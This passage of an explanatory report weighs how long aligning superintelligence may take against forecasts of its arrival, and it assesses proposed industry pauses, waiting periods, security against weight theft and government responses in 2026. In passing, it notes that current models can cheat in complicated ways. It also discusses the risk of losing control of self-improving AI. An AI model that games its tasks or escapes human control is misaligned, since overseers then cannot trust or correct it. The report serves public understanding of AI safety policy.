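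His figure resembles Yudkowsky's claim on Arbital of up to two extra years, but Yudkowsky meant that as a minimum. Amodei is more optimistic about what careful developers can achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he said the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". These include how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi describes this as faith in operational excellence plus moderate caution, and complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't. Good practice matters for today's models, but nobody yet knows which practices would work on a superintelligence.

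Paul Christiano gives odds rather than a number of years. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The chance that at least one works could still be well above 50%. For example, it would be 78% if there were three approaches that each had a 40% chance and failed independently. But several current approaches rely on people recognising good behaviour, so they would probably fail together, and developers would need to know which one had worked before they trusted it. In his November lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano called the existing fixes "promising but partial".

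The AI Futures Project expects a much longer wait than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues do not believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the help AI might give with the research.

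MIRI is the most pessimistic of these groups, although it gives no number of years in *The Problem*. Its researchers expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. If superintelligence became possible in 2028, their forecast would imply a lag of at least two years, with no upper limit. The 25-year problems that Soares described belong to a toy model and aren't a MIRI estimate, though readers sometimes credit MIRI with an estimate of decades. MIRI blames the field's current understanding and methods for the danger, so it presumably wouldn't expect more years of the same research to be enough.

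### Time needed and time available

An estimate of how long alignment will take is different from a forecast of how long researchers have, and Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, disagree about the latter. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of a rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion within three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

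Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on how difficult alignment is and still disagree about whether there is an emergency. If both thought alignment needed eight more years, Kokotajlo would predict a lag of about seven years, and Erdil would predict no lag, with several years to spare.

| Who | Time available | Time alignment needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, late 2026 | SAR probably in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | Many years, if the risk is to be very small |
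| Christiano, November 2026 | One-third chance of superintelligence within a year | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents that could take over the internet possible in 6 to 12 months | One or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk |
| MIRI, 2024 | Possibly a year or two, probably under two decades | Not stated; current methods are inadequate |
| Erdil, November 2026 | About 14 years to full automation | Not stated |

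Everyone in the table comments on when powerful AI will arrive, but only two say how much time alignment needs, and neither gives an exact figure. This is partly because forecasters can extend measured trends in capability but have no such trends for alignment.

Amodei is also talking about a large reduction in risk, while Lifland is talking about a very small remaining risk, so the same person could agree with both. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for someone who is very unsure how hard alignment is.

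| Deliberate delay | Chance that alignment is ready in time | Chance that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% |
| 1 year | 45% | 55% |
| 2 years | 55% | 45% |
| 5 years | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 20% |
| 20 years | 90% | 10% |

The first two years of delay remove more than a third of the danger, which fits Amodei's claim. Lifland's claim also fits, because 20 years still leave a 10% chance of failure. If alignment might take two years or fifty, the first years of delay should help most, and the last part of the risk should shrink very slowly. The two disagree mainly about that last part. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, but Lifland thinks that would probably take an international agreement.

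### How much delay the current proposals would bring

Forecasts based on models usually assume that nobody slows down on purpose. A deliberate delay of *D* years moves the superintelligence date by *D*. In the simple model of the previous section, the lag then becomes

lag = A/a − (C/c + D)

or zero, if the result is negative. With A = 10, C = 2 and a fivefold speed-up of both kinds of research, a delay of 1.6 years would remove the lag completely. But a delay can also make *a* smaller, because a company that stops building stronger models also gives up stronger AI researchers. If its alignment work went only twice as fast, alignment would take five years instead of two, and the delay would have to last 4.6 years. The aligned date would then have moved three years later as well.

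The delays companies have adopted or proposed are far shorter than this. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continue. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following.

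Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait. Lifland's group used its computer model to estimate what each measure would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
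| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and then use them in the postponed run. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer waiting period also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

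Even the most effective of these measures would gain less than six months, while the lower end of Amodei's own range is a year. The staff transfers may therefore matter more for alignment than the delay. Moving well over 100 people to safety and security is a large change in a field that had about 300 full-time technical researchers a few years ago, although many of those who moved will work on security instead of alignment.

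### What would have to hold for a delay to help

A delay is useful only if alignment research makes progress during it. It would be most valuable if much of the research has to be done in sequence, because companies can't replace calendar time by hiring more people. It would be less valuable if the important failures appear only in stronger models, because researchers who had studied the same models for two years might have already learned most of what they could from them.

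Rivals would also have to slow down. If the leading company is six months ahead and stops alone, it can delay superintelligence by at most six months. Companies in the same country could agree to stop together, but Amodei says some coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. They would also have to check on each other. He proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with regulators. Anthropic has begun to do this, though thezvi says AI companies are giving evaluators less access than promised to protect their trade secrets.

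Lifland believes the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years that alignment needs, so the United States could not wait that long without an agreement. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei supposes, particularly if China would have to advance AI on its own rather than follow American companies. Amodei wants to protect the lead by limiting exports of advanced chips and strengthening measures against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission.

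These measures might gain time, but they could also make an agreement less likely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese response to Amodei's essay called it a "Cold War playbook". The state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty on superintelligence. The better policy depends on how long alignment will take. A lead of a year or so, protected by export controls, might be enough if Amodei's estimate is right, but would be of little use if Lifland is right.

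Theft of a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, could end a slowdown. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If a company builds a dangerous system and stops to work on its alignment, a foreign government could steal the weights before that work is done. The company would then face a rival with an equally capable system and possibly less caution, and it could no longer safely wait. Zvi summarises Christiano as saying that it seems impossible to protect a model from a state once the big cloud companies are running it on a substantial share of the world's chips. The chance of protecting a model is somewhat better if it stays inside one company.

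Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their weights and research secrets safe. Lifland and colleagues think that if companies train a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the methods used to build it, and perhaps the weights too. Anthropic says it now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

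Unused computing power could also undo some of the delay. If governments banned large training runs for two years but let the stock of chips keep growing 3.3-fold a year, companies would have about 11 times as many chips when the ban ended. A training run that used them all could cause a sudden jump in capability at a time when developers most need each model to resemble the one before. Governments could avoid this by limiting chip production too, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. Lifland favours limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This would also slow the search for better algorithms, which postponing a single training run hardly affects.

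### Early time and late time

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay, reconstructs what Sam Altman seemed to believe about timing. It argues that an extra month late in AGI development is worth more than one early on, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and lawmakers can respond to dangers they have seen. By this reasoning, a company should use the available chips early so that progress is gradual later, even if AGI comes sooner as a result. The essay adds that the few Western companies leading the field in 2023 might agree on a slowdown more easily than a larger, more varied group would later.

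One reader worked out what this means for a pause. Suppose better algorithms and better chips contribute equally to progress, and a six-month pause stops only the work on algorithms. Because chips keep improving, the pause delays dangerous AI by only three months. Developers gain six months with weaker systems but lose three with stronger ones, so the pause is worthwhile only if a month with the stronger systems is worth less than two months with the weaker ones. Another reader guessed that time with the stronger systems is ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would do five times as much harm as good.

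The same reasoning now supports slowing down more strongly. Models can already act as agents, cheat in complicated ways and do a good deal of AI research, so the more valuable period has arguably begun. Amodei makes essentially this argument when he contrasts 2023 with 2026. Experience since 2023 also counts against the idea that moving fast early makes later progress more gradual, since METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's pace has recently doubled. A critic of the essay objected from the start that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff.

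People who agree that a delay is more valuable later in AI development still disagree about whether to slow down now. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One argument from his conversation with Kokotajlo is that people still wouldn't understand what is at stake. If political support for a pause lasts only a year or two, countries that pause now may have no support left when the danger is clearer. Christiano would slow down now until developers have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most. His argument seems stronger as long as companies use the early delay to improve security, because a company that can't protect its weights may be unable to use the more valuable time later.

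### What waiting costs

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year delay would lead to many deaths. Some of those deaths might be avoidable. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and clinical trials would take years whatever AI invented.

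A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce risk to justify the lost benefits. Suppose someone cares equally about each of the next 40 years and thinks a catastrophe would destroy everything of value in them. Giving up one year of AI's benefits would lose at most a fortieth of that value, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. For someone who cares equally about each of the next 1,000 years, the threshold is 0.1 points. On these assumptions, anyone who shares Amodei's view that a year or two would greatly reduce a serious risk should want the delay.

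Amodei supports slowing down but calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states, so the case against it would rest on AI's benefits and on Amodei's confidence in safe development, which Lifland and MIRI do not share.

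### The calls of 2026 and the response

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, because each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory commented that a slowdown would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

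In his September essay, Amodei went further, proposing that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to shorten the alignment lag, because a company could still use its best models internally to build a superintelligence.

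Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". ETV Bharat notes that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and neither promise limits how fast the companies improve their models. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

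Some members of Congress want to go much further. The news site Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. In November Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to pass such measures.

Even companies that support slowing down have found it hard to agree on a method. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. On 30 November OpenAI offered its own in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before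 crossing each new capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

This proposal could prolong a slowdown beyond the alignment lag. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI fears humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The company also says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". It says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

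Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that superintelligence is arriving and that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without limits. He wrote that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to act differently. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it slow down. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China.

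The AI Futures Project has a similar plan. On 10 November it called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and its *AI 2040* scenarios describe what it would do next. Under Plan A, governments agree to slow down together. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would follow Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it can without losing and trying to slow China down. Lifland thinks an early pause would also show China that the United States is serious.

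In his second essay, Amodei instead asks Congress for a law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and control the overall pace of progress. Lifland supports the first three measures and thinks the waiting period is promising but too short. Until Congress passes such a law, the pace depends mainly on the companies. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its six-week delay if its security is not good enough by January.
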